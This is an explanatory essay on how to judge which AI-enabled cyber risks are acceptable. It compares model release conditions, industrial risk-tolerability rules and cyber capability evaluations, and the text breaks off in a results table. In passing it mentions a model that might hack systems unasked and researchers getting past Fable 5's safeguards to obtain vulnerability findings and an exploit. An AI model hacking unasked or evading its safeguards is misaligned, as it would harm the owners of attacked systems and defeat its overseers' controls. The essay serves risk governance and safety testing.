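# How to judge which AI-enabled cyber risks are acceptable

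## The decision and the terms it is made in

AI-enabled cyber risk is the risk that people will use artificial intelligence to break into computers, steal or lock the data on them, or shut down the services that run on them. The same ability that lets a general-purpose AI model write and repair software also lets it find flaws in that software. The developer of such a model must therefore decide who can use it and on what terms, given that some of the people who want it are criminals or work for hostile governments.

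The developer can choose among four release conditions, or ways of making a model available. It can keep the model internal, for its own staff. It can offer trusted access, which gives verified users cyber capabilities that it blocks for everyone else. It can open the model to the public through a service it runs, with safeguards that refuse or block dangerous requests. Or it can publish the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Nobody can recall the weights after they are published.

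Developers took all four routes in 2026. In November Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed the public release of its newest model by six weeks and limited its use even among employees, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company feared that people might misuse the model and that the model itself might hack systems unasked. In June it had released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of vetted security partners, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. The Chinese company Zhipu AI published the weights of its model GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, a competitor, judge in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu released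 the model without meaningful safeguards.

The Fable and Mythos pair shows that the decision depends on the release conditions as well as the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same model can be unacceptable as open weights or as a public service but potentially acceptable under strong enough trusted access. The paper expresses the difference as a multiplier, here called the exposure factor, which is the harm expected under a given release condition divided by the harm expected under public access through a service. Public access therefore scores 1. Open weights can score higher, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safety layers and build it into automated tools.

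### Flaws, fixes and break-ins

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that could let someone do things they have no permission to do. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that makes use of a vulnerability. A patch is the maintainer's fix, which protects a system only after somebody installs it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, so no patch exists yet. Arntz (2026) reports in *Update Windows* that Microsoft's October 2026 updates dealt with a record 1,413 vulnerabilities, including a Windows flaw that attackers were already using.

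A software flaw can do damage long after it has been discovered and fixed. Synology makes storage devices on which households and small offices keep their files and backups. A patch for one serious flaw in the devices' operating system has existed since 2024. Suriq's *Synology DSM C3RB3R ransomware* (2026) describes how, in November 2026, criminals were using ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays, to encrypt devices whose owners had never installed the patch.

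Publishing a patch also carries a risk, since a skilled reader can work backward from the fix to the flaw. This used to take time and expertise. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

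A successful attack takes more than an exploit. An intruder typically has to get into a network, run code there, move from the first machine to more valuable ones, and then take the data or lock it. Anterola and colleagues treat these stages as a chain, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attack. Getting in is the exception because the intruder has several ways to do it, such as exploiting a vulnerability or tricking an employee. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) calls finding one of the exploits from the Firefox work "only one step in a multi-stage process." That exploit could take files from the computer of anyone who visited a certain web page, but a thief would first have to set up the page and wait for victims.

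### One skill, two uses

It is hard to train a model to defend but refuse to attack, because the two involve largely the same work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the page on its trusted-access program, attributes the cyber ability of its model Mythos Preview to a general ability to understand and modify complex software. Defenders must find a flaw before they can repair it, and they often have to show that it can be exploited to be sure it matters. A request to find the weak points in a piece of code can be worded identically whether it comes from the code's owner or a thief.

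This difficulty arose within days of Fable 5's release. Researchers at Amazon found a way past the model's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic regarded the results as routine defensive work but still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also increases the number of harmless requests blocked during everyday coding and debugging. OpenAI has similarly warned that the safeguards on Astra, the first model to reach the "Critical" cyber level in OpenAI's own framework, may interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). Safeguards therefore also hinder honest users, some of whom are defenders.

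### More harm than what?

Uplift is how much an AI model improves what a person or group can do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) separates gains in the quality of attacks from gains in their quantity. For example, a ransomware gang that learns no new skills from a model may still use it to attack twice as many firms. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates uplift in the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed, and how much harm each successful attack does.

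Cybercrime was a large business before any of these models existed. Baseline harm is the yearly damage from cyberattacks and cybercrime that would occur without a given model, and a fair estimate of the model's effect excludes it. Marginal risk, a stricter notion, is the risk a model adds beyond what is already possible with other models and tools, including competitors' recent releases.

Whether a model's risk seems acceptable can depend on what the model is compared with. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, as Anterola and colleagues classify it, uses a world without generative AI as the baseline. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons uses the tools available in 2021. A new model may look alarming against either baseline but add very little to the risk from models already on sale. The argument over Fable 5 was largely about this choice of baseline. Anthropic reported that several less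 capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and an executive at another company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and likewise saw no risk beyond what publicly available models already posed, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

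### Capability, harm and tolerability

People who argue about these releases often fail to separate three questions: what a model can do, how much harm follows from that, and how much harm is tolerable. Separating them helps because the first two need different kinds of evidence, and the third is ultimately a value judgment.

Researchers can test what a model can do, for instance on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where they can measure attack ability safely and repeatably. Developers have based most of their rules on such results. A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which safeguards or restrictions become mandatory. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability as a common proxy for risk among developers.

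Capability is an imperfect stand-in for risk, because harm also depends on how many people want to attack, whether they can get the model, and how well prepared their targets are. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) complained in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and neglected how likely this was. Lambert's view of the risk from GLM-5.3 changed even though the model's abilities did not. More than a month after Zhipu published the weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He grew more nervous after a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures that people in the field named "Black October."

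Even with perfect estimates, people can disagree about whether a release is acceptable. Suppose, using invented figures, that a public release will add $100 million a year to the losses from ransomware and save software owners $150 million in repairs and prevented attacks. Someone who cares only about the total will accept the release. Someone else will object that the losses fall on clinics and small shops while most of the savings go to large technology firms, and will reject the release or accept it only with compensation. Further testing of the model won't resolve this disagreement, because they already agree on the facts.

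A risk threshold is a stated amount of likelihood and harm beyond which a risk is considered intolerable. In the form Koessler and colleagues give, the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. We can measure whether a release would cross that line, but measurement can't determine X and Y. Choosing them requires weighing harms against benefits, deciding how much the cost of precautions should count, and taking an attitude toward uncertainty about all of it. As a small example, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" had Mythos leaked in April. He later mostly stood by the prediction but doubted the word "fine", which he now thinks is right for readers who already expected some hard years but understates the matter for those who didn't.

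### Who decides, and who pays

Developers mostly decide for themselves which cyber risks are acceptable, under rules they wrote. OpenAI wrote the scale on which Astra is "Critical," ran the assessment, and chose to plan a broad release while reserving the strongest cyber features for a small group. Anthropic set its own six-week delay, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend it.

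The US government began intervening in this arrangement in June 2026, when President Trump signed an order setting up federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was described as voluntary. Ten days later the government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government eased the controls and then lifted them at the end of the month. OpenAI meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers approved by the administration. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, objected that there was no law, process or oversight.

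Legislators have moved more slowly. California, New York and Illinois have passed what Amodei classes as transparency legislation, and he now wants binding rules and technical testing like those in aviation. Anterola and colleagues read the California law as penalizing a developer only for failing to follow its own framework, which lets the developer decide how strict the standard is. Courts have played a smaller part. The lawsuit that O'Brien mentions, still in the federal courts in June, arose from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of AI, not from a decision about release.

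Koessler and colleagues hold that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to define a risk threshold. This view is attractive because the people hurt by cyberattacks have no say in a model's release. In October 2026, a cybersecurity incident forced the University of New Mexico's hospital system to turn ambulances away and cancel appointments at more than 30 clinics (Associated Press, *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients*, 2026). Such incidents harm patients whether or not the attacker used AI. Small firms face ransomware without a security team, and individuals lose money to phishing, messages that trick people into handing over passwords or payments. The FBI's internet crime center received 859,532 complaints in 2024.

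The maintainers of free software, many of them volunteers, bear a less visible burden. They must check a report and write a fix for every flaw that a model finds in their code. When the programmer Simon Willison read the Glasswing announcement in April, he expected an "inevitable barrage of vulnerabilities." Anthropic set aside $4 million in donations for open-source security organizations.

Withholding a model also shifts risk. Defenders who aren't trusted partners have to wait, and some attackers will find a substitute before those defenders do. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists the quantities that would determine whether defenders or attackers lose more, but nobody has measured them. They include the time and cost for defenders to obtain an adequate legal substitute, and the harm from attackers who would gain the means only through an easy public release.

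### The order of the judgment

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes standard risk management as running from planning through identification, analysis and evaluation to mitigation. For cyber misuse, this roughly means that decision-makers first adopt a rule for calling a risk tolerable. They then collect evidence from tests and real incidents on what attackers gain, and estimate how much harm cyberattacks already do. They combine the two in a risk model, which calculates expected harm as the number of attack attempts times the chance that each succeeds times the damage per success. They weigh this harm against what defenders gain, including any head start (the time defenders have with a capability before attackers obtain an equivalent one), and compare the result with the written limits of the company and the law. If the risk is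 too high, they restrict access and estimate it again. They also have to consider what rival and open models already offer, because a restriction achieves little against an attacker who can get the same ability elsewhere. In practice people go back and forth between these steps, but the rule should come before the estimate because, as Koessler and colleagues note, companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that whatever risk they found was acceptable.

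## Rules for calling a risk tolerable

Regulators of factories, aircraft and nuclear plants have been deciding how much risk is tolerable for far longer than AI developers have. Four of their rules are relevant to the release of a cyber-capable model. A fixed ceiling forbids any activity whose expected harm exceeds a stated amount. A net-benefit rule permits an activity that does more good than harm. The British rule of "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. A precautionary rule sets stricter limits where the harm is uncertain or irreversible.

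### What each rule asks for

A ceiling accepts a release only if the harm it adds each year is no greater than a set limit. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, explains how it makes decisions in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which bases this kind of rule on equity. Everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, so large benefits to other people can't justify an exemption. Under such a rule, officials often judge against unrealistic worst cases and then spend too much preventing them. A ceiling also ignores benefits entirely. If the limit is $1 billion, a release that adds $1.1 billion of harm fails even if it saves $50 billion.

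The strictness of a ceiling depends on what it covers. Koessler and colleagues recount that American regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch, then replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. The separate limits had added up to 90 in a million, so the total hardly changed. AI has no such limit on total risk. Ten models that each add $900 million of risk would all pass a $1 billion ceiling, though Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Tiers* that society accepts the risk from all the companies together.

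The net benefit rule adds a second quantity, B, the yearly savings to defenders. It selects the option with the largest B − H and rejects them all if none is above zero. HSE says the rule's weakness is that it sets no upper limit on harm. The rule also requires a measure of B. Maritime regulators borrowed a ratio of risk to benefit from aviation and used company revenue to measure benefit, but Koessler and colleagues think revenue would miss much of AI's benefit. It would certainly miss the work of a volunteer who uses a model to repair free software. Caputo and colleagues conclude that risk managers should concentrate on harm until they can measure benefits better. That is understandable, but for cyber it isn't neutral, because leaving benefits out amounts to valuing them at zero.

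ALARP applies to the next precaution rather than the whole activity. The operator divides the cost of the precaution by the value of the harm it would avert, and must adopt it unless the ratio exceeds some factor k, beyond which the cost is grossly disproportionate. Koessler and colleagues trace the framework to Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, and the courts interpreted the underlying duty in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document on major chemical hazards, reduces the duty to two questions for the operator: what more could I do, and why haven't I done it? The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever creates the risk.

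The judgment then depends on k. The guidance sets k at 1 or more, because a lower value would be biased against safety, and mentions a suggested maximum of 10 for risks close to intolerable. It states that there is no agreed way to increase k between those values. Koessler and colleagues cite critics who call the principle vague and blame it for excessive caution and stifled innovation.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, multiplying likelihood by severity appears to give an infinite risk. It proposes ALARP as a solution, but ALARP probably doesn't solve the problem. If the harm averted is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to it, so the operator would have to take every precaution imaginable. Losses from cyberattacks can be enormous but are finite, so the problem doesn't arise for them in this form.

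Precaution has no agreed formula, but one version is to accept a release only if H + m ≤ L, where m is a margin that grows with uncertainty and with how hard the harm would be to undo. HSE moves toward more stringent measures for the same two reasons, and warns against treating a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk. The rule's weak point is that the precautionary principle doesn't set the size of m. Caution can also lead to deaths and financial losses if the thing withheld would have prevented attacks. Reversibility varies in cyber misuse. An insurer can repay stolen money, but nobody can make leaked medical records secret again or recall published weights.

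Developers sometimes appeal to another standard when they say that their safeguards are the best available. HSE calls this a technology-based criterion and shows that it can be too strict, using the example of a furniture maker who would have to keep the workshop as clean as a medicine factory. For a dangerous model the criterion can be too lax, since the best available safeguards may still not be good enough.

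In practice HSE combines the rules by dividing risks into three regions. In the unacceptable region, at the top, it rules out an activity whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. In the broadly acceptable region, at the bottom, it usually asks for nothing further. In the tolerable region between them, people put up with a risk for its benefits, and the operator must keep it as low as reasonably practicable. Industry widely uses the document to set its own criteria, according to *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues.

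### The British limits and the frequency curve

HSE considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 unacceptable for workers in all but exceptional groups. For members of the public who bear a risk in the wider interest of society, the limit is 1 in 10,000. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for anyone. The ordinary risk of dying from all causes, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100 a year. HSE concedes that risks rarely reach the upper limits. Even in British construction, about 1 in 21,000 workers died in 1999–2000.

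A limit on each person's risk doesn't distinguish between fifty accidents that each kill one person and one explosion that kills fifty. Regulators therefore also use FN-curves. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The curve for a dangerous site slopes downward because big accidents are rarer than small ones. The regulator draws a limit line that the curve must stay below.

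HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its likelihood is greater than 1 in 5,000 a year. Its chemical-hazards guidance extends this point to a line covering other death tolls by assuming a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes. The number of deaths multiplied by the maximum yearly frequency is therefore always 0.01 (50 ÷ 5,000), which gives a limit of 1 in 50,000 a year for 500 deaths and 1 in 500,000 a year for 5,000 deaths.

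Some regulators set disproportionately stricter limits for larger accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit, as Koessler and colleagues report it, allows an accident with 10 deaths once in 100,000 years, but each tenfold rise in deaths cuts the permitted frequency a hundredfold. An accident with 1,000 deaths is therefore allowed only once in a billion years, whereas HSE's limit would allow it once in 100,000 years, though for a different kind of plant. Tightening the limit as steeply as the Dutch do isn't obviously wiser. HSE's guidance reports that researchers had questioned explicitly giving large accidents extra weight, and its inspectors switched to relying on the expected number of deaths.

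These figures came from political judgment rather than calculation. HSE derived its 50-death criterion from the case of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. Other countries have reached very different numbers. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

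### From accidents to attackers

HSE warns that its 50-death criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Writing about nuclear power in 1992, HSE had already denied that exactly the same limits should apply to every industry. The criterion may suit ransomware even less, because a ransomware attack has less in common with an accident at a chemical plant than a dam failure does.

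The main difference is that attackers respond to defenses. A corroded valve fails at a rate engineers can measure, and strengthening the pipe next to it doesn't make it fail more often. But a gang that meets better defenses at banks may turn to hospitals. Last year's frequency of attacks is therefore a weak guide to the year after a model release, because the release changes both what attackers can do and how defenders respond. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, makes a similar contrast between AI misuse and the unintentional failures that concern aviation. It adds that when AI risk estimates include numbers, these often come from experts rather than historical data.

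One flaw in widely used software can also expose thousands of organizations at once, so someone estimating cyber losses cannot treat each organization's losses as independent, the way an engineer often can with explosions at separate plants. Estimates of the largest losses must also rely on the fewest past cases.

Limits on individual risk are the hardest of these rules to apply to AI-enabled cyber risks. A factory endangers the people who live near it, but a misused model spreads the danger across everyone who uses a connected computer or needs hospital care. In a country of 60 million, attacks that killed 60 people a year would raise the average person's annual risk of death by 1 in a million, which HSE considers broadly acceptable. Attacks would have to kill 6,000 people a year to reach its upper limit for the public. HSE acknowledges that many small individual risks can add up to a total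 that society rejects. Its limits also don't cover financial losses, which make up most of the damage from cybercrime.

Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is one of the AI risks best suited to numerical limits, because the field has mature methods, an existing baseline of harm and systems for reporting incidents. They also expect minor harms to appear before major ones, because attackers exploit easy targets first, which would give regulators a warning. This is convincing for ransomware and fraud, which happen often enough to count, but much less so for a rare attack on a power grid by a government that has kept its methods secret. A month without reported incidents after a release is also poor evidence of safety, because an intruder may go unnoticed for longer.

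The structure of these rules also works for AI-enabled cyber risks, with a line no benefit can excuse crossing and a region below it where the operator must keep improving. The curve works too if its horizontal axis shows dollars lost instead of deaths, but the British numbers don't carry over. Some industries also treat deliberate harm separately from accidents. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* notes that American aviation regulators address misuse by looking for weaknesses in access control and staff screening. For an AI model, the counterpart is deciding who gets to use it.

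### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung want companies to set written risk thresholds, which state the likelihood and severity of harm they will accept, partly because companies may otherwise be tempted to approve a risk in hindsight. They also argue that risk thresholds address harm to society directly, whereas a capability threshold may target an ability that turns out to be harmless. Risk thresholds can use the same units for different dangers, so a company doesn't unknowingly tolerate ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons. They require the company to act on its risk estimates, but leave developers free to find cheaper ways to meet the threshold.

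The main argument against relying on risk thresholds is that the estimates are poor. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know the attackers. A threshold also gives a company a motive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that it could help to use outside assessors, and to split an attack into stages and have different people estimate each stage without seeing the rest.

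One proposal is to use the risk threshold mainly to choose the capability threshold. A company first decides how much harm is tolerable. It then builds a risk model to find the level of ability at which the modeled damage would exceed that limit, and tests each new system against that level. Suppose a company sets its limit at $1 billion a year and estimates that a public AI model would reach this once it could break into half the office networks on a cyber range unaided. The company would then set the capability threshold at breaking into half the networks.

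Test results are much less uncertain than estimates of worldwide damage, so they are a firmer basis for deciding on a particular release. Koessler and colleagues still want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds, but not to determine them. A company could keep a capability threshold that its risk estimates suggest is too lax if it has good reason to distrust those estimates. They would also use risk thresholds directly to catch capability thresholds that are out of date. If a risk threshold is crossed, the company might notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests.

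This arrangement moves the uncertainty into the figure of half the networks but doesn't remove it. Any mistake in the risk model behind that figure carries over to it, and the figure goes out of date when defenders patch faster or attackers build better tools around the same AI model. The arrangement's main advantage is that the company has to argue about the uncertain part before it has a finished product to sell, and outsiders can then check the test result.

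Companies have often skipped the first step, which is to set a risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 4% on this step because its framework promised not to tolerate certain risks of "severe harm" but did not define the phrase. Without a stated tolerance, nobody can tell whether a capability threshold is too high or too low.

### How much margin to leave

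*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, argues for setting thresholds well below the level that would be disastrous. It recommends "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, because risk estimates are uncertain and tests may not reveal everything a model can do. Users can also get around safeguards, or remove them from a model whose weights they hold, so the paper proposes that some thresholds ignore safeguards. It recommends acting when a model brings a "substantial" increase in risk instead of waiting for a "severe" one. For models intended for open-weight release, it suggests a threshold perhaps halfway to the ability of a human expert.

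A developer can also add a margin statistically, by requiring the upper end of the plausible range for uplift, not just the average estimate, to fall below the threshold. If the range straddles the threshold, the Berkeley paper recommends collecting a larger sample before deciding. It advises against treating every measurable gain as intolerable, partly because that would penalize developers for testing carefully.

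For cyber operations, the Berkeley recommendations define risk as intolerable when a model is expert enough to help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks and its abilities change attackers' methods faster than defenses develop. A laboratory can test the model's expertise, but whether attackers are outpacing defenders depends on conditions outside the laboratory and can change even if the model does not.

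Caputo and colleagues would use a larger safety margin when the measurement error or the potential harm is greater. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires a safety margin, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often omit it.

In cyber, a safety margin also does harm, because keeping a model below the dangerous level keeps it from people who would have used it to repair their software. The Berkeley paper partly accepts this. It suggests a more adaptive threshold for cyber because software patches are usually quicker and cheaper than physical defenses against biological or chemical weapons. But it also says that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk. Koessler and colleagues offer a way to hold both views, which is to weigh the benefits when setting the threshold but not when applying it.

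### One release under several rules

An invented example shows how much the rules differ. A developer can release a model to the public or only to vetted users. Public release would add $3 billion a year in attack harm and save defenders $5 billion a year. Restricted release would add $0.6 billion a year in harm and save defenders $2 billion.

| Rule | Calculation | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | Public: 5 − 3 = +$2.0 billion. Restricted: 2 − 0.6 = +$1.4 billion | Public |
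| Ceiling of $1 billion on added harm | Public adds $3 billion and fails. Restricted adds $0.6 billion and passes | Restricted |
| Gross disproportion | Restricting averts $2.4 billion of harm and gives up $3 billion of savings, a ratio of 1.25 | Restricted |

Restricting the model to vetted users would give up $3 billion of savings to avert $2.4 billion of harm. The cost exceeds the benefit, but not grossly, so the disproportion rule requires the restriction unless the factor k is below 1.25, in which case it allows public release. Withholding the model from everyone would avert a further $0.6 billion of harm and give up a further $2 billion of savings, a ratio of 3.3. At HSE's suggested maximum of 10, the rule would therefore keep the model from the vetted users as well. A developer's promise to reduce risk "as far as reasonable" commits it to very little until it states k.

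ALARP assumes that the cost of a safety measure is mostly money and its benefit is safety, as in a chemical plant. In this case, restricting the model also reduces safety, because defenders lose access to it. Suppose $2 billion of the $3 billion in benefits lost to restriction is damage from attacks that defenders would have stopped with the public model. Restriction then prevents $2.4 billion of attack damage but allows another $2 billion, a net reduction of $0.4 billion. The remaining cost is $1 billion, so the ratio of cost to damage reduction rises from 1.25 to 2.5. HSE tells its officials to examine whether reducing one risk increases another, and for cyber misuse that check can change the decision.

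Precaution becomes relevant when the $3 billion estimate of harm is uncertain. Suppose there is a two-in-three chance that public release adds $1 billion of harm and a one-in-three chance that it adds $7 billion, which still averages $3 billion. In the bad case, the first year would bring a net loss of $2 billion. A developer that offers the model through its own service could notice the harm after three months and withdraw the model, limiting the loss to about $0.5 billion, but a developer that had published the weights could not. If the savings are the same whether the harm is low or high, the average net benefit is $2.5 billion for the service and $2.0 billion for the weights. Part of the case for precaution therefore needs no special rule, since an ordinary cost-benefit calculation can include the value of being able to reverse a decision.

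Even the cautious choice can fail once a safety margin is applied. If the plausible range for restricted release is $0.3 billion to $1.2 billion, the central estimate is below the $1 billion ceiling but the upper end is above it. The Berkeley advice is that the developer should then measure further before treating the release as safe.

### Fairness, consent and who sets the level

Net benefit doesn't address the objection that clinics and small shops may bear the losses while large firms collect the savings. In the example, the winners from public release could pay the victims their full $3 billion and still be $2 billion ahead. Paying them would mostly resolve the objection, at least for losses that money can repair. But a release can have a net benefit without any such payment. Victims of a ransomware attack also seldom know whether a model helped the attacker, let alone who should compensate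 them.

One response is to give victims' losses extra weight. If a dollar of attack harm counts for more than $1.25 of savings, restricted release beats public release in the example. The disproportion test gives the same 1.25 because its factor, k, is also a weight on harm. A regulator may choose a high k because it doubts the estimates or because it is concerned for the people who get hurt, and it would help to know which.

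Another response is to protect particular people directly. Koessler and colleagues report that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. HSE's guidance similarly allows assessors to raise k when a hospital is near a chemical site. A cyber rule could set a separate, lower ceiling for attacks on medical services, so that savings elsewhere could not offset them. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established principle that takes the opposite approach, called "globally at least equivalent", under which a new risk may be acceptable if an equal or greater reduction has occurred elsewhere. This is reasonable when the same people gain and lose, but it leaves the problem unsolved when a bank's losses fall and a village clinic's rise.

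Consent is part of the reason HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers. A worker gets wages and at least some choice about the job, while a neighbor of the plant gets neither. Victims of cyberattacks are in the neighbor's position. They can't each be asked for permission, because nobody knows in advance who they will be. Requiring unanimous consent would also stop almost every release, including those that would prevent more attacks than they cause. In practice, a public body can instead consent on their behalf, after a process in which they can be heard.

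Nearly everyone who has written on the subject, including Koessler and colleagues, would rather not leave companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Caputo and colleagues say that public deliberation and governments should settle this. In a survey of AI experts cited in the Berkeley paper, between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. Even the Frontier Model Forum, whose members currently decide how to balance risk and benefit themselves, grants that the final balance needs public discussion and appropriate governance.

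The public doesn't always judge a risk by its average. In 1993 four young people died while canoeing at Lyme Bay in England. The historical risk from such activities was low, and Britain normally reserved licensing for much greater hazards, but consultation confirmed that people wanted licensing anyway. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took this as a fair expression of how much care society expects from organizations that take charge of children. People might likewise tolerate a good deal of credit-card fraud but very little interference with emergency rooms, and adding up the losses in dollars would hide that preference.

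A national government is still an imperfect judge, because the victims may live anywhere. The Berkeley paper points out that infrastructure damage a rich country could withstand may be catastrophic in a poorer one. The country that hosts the developer would collect much of the revenue and could authorize a release whose worst effects fall on people with no vote there. An international limit would address this problem better than a national one. But the published limits for an accident with 1,000 deaths already differ by a factor of 100,000, and those limits cover dangers that governments understand far better than AI-enabled cyber risks.

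## What tests and incidents show about attackers' gains

To apply any of these rules, a developer has to know how much a model would help attackers. Tests can measure what the model does on its own, but evidence of how much a criminal gains from using it has to come from trials with human participants and from real attacks.

### Puzzles and known flaws

The simplest tests are questions about computer security. A high score shows knowledge of the subject, but plenty of people with that knowledge couldn't break into a system. Hacking puzzles, known as capture-the-flag challenges, come closer to testing whether a model can break in, because it has to exploit a weakness in a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

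The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, grades its cybersecurity puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them. The hardest usually require at least ten years of experience. No model could solve puzzles at that level before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

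Many such tests are now so easy that they no longer distinguish between the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company retired its own puzzles for this reason. The research group Epoch AI thinks near-perfect scores on several tests also hid how much better Mythos Preview was than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

Developers have moved on to tests built from real vulnerabilities that maintainers have fixed. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the vulnerable software and the patch, and earns credit for each stage it reaches toward a complete exploit. Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning setting. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 built complete exploits in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%.

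Much of the gap between those two figures could come from how they are scored. OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds, whereas Anthropic's figure is the share of all runs that succeed. If all the flaws were equally hard, a model that succeeded in 54% of runs would succeed at least once in five tries on 98% of the flaws (1 − 0.46⁵). Some flaws are surely harder than others, so the actual five-try figure would be lower.

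OpenAI also suspects that Astra's score is inflated because its training data may have included the old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different one and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a second test set from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Memory can't fully explain Astra's performance, because on this set it still produced complete exploits much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days.

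The conditions of a test can matter as much as the model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 known crashes in an old version of Firefox and asked for working exploits. It produced them in 245 of 250 trials, though the test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines hostile code. Anthropic also tested the model on fully patched open-source software, with roughly 830 starting points and no hints about where to look. It found at least a minor flaw in 78.7% of trials but reached the top grade on only 17 targets. The model's exploitation rate was 98% in the first test and about 2% in the second, largely because more of the work had already been done for it in the first.

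### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

An exploit is only one part of an attack, so AISI built a cyber range to test whether a model can carry out the rest. The range, called The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

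The model starts with access to the test network, so it doesn't have to break in. The network contains weaknesses that are common in real ones, such as outdated software and reused passwords, and its builders made sure the final goal can be reached. It has no human defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm.

Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A run of that length cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

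Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and never completed the range. In April, an early version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, averaging 22 steps. GPT-5.5 also completed it within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported higher scores for GPT-5.5 and for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The most recent result in the table, for Claude Opus 5, comes from AISI findings that Anthropic reprinted when it released the model.

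| Model | Completed runs | Exact 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
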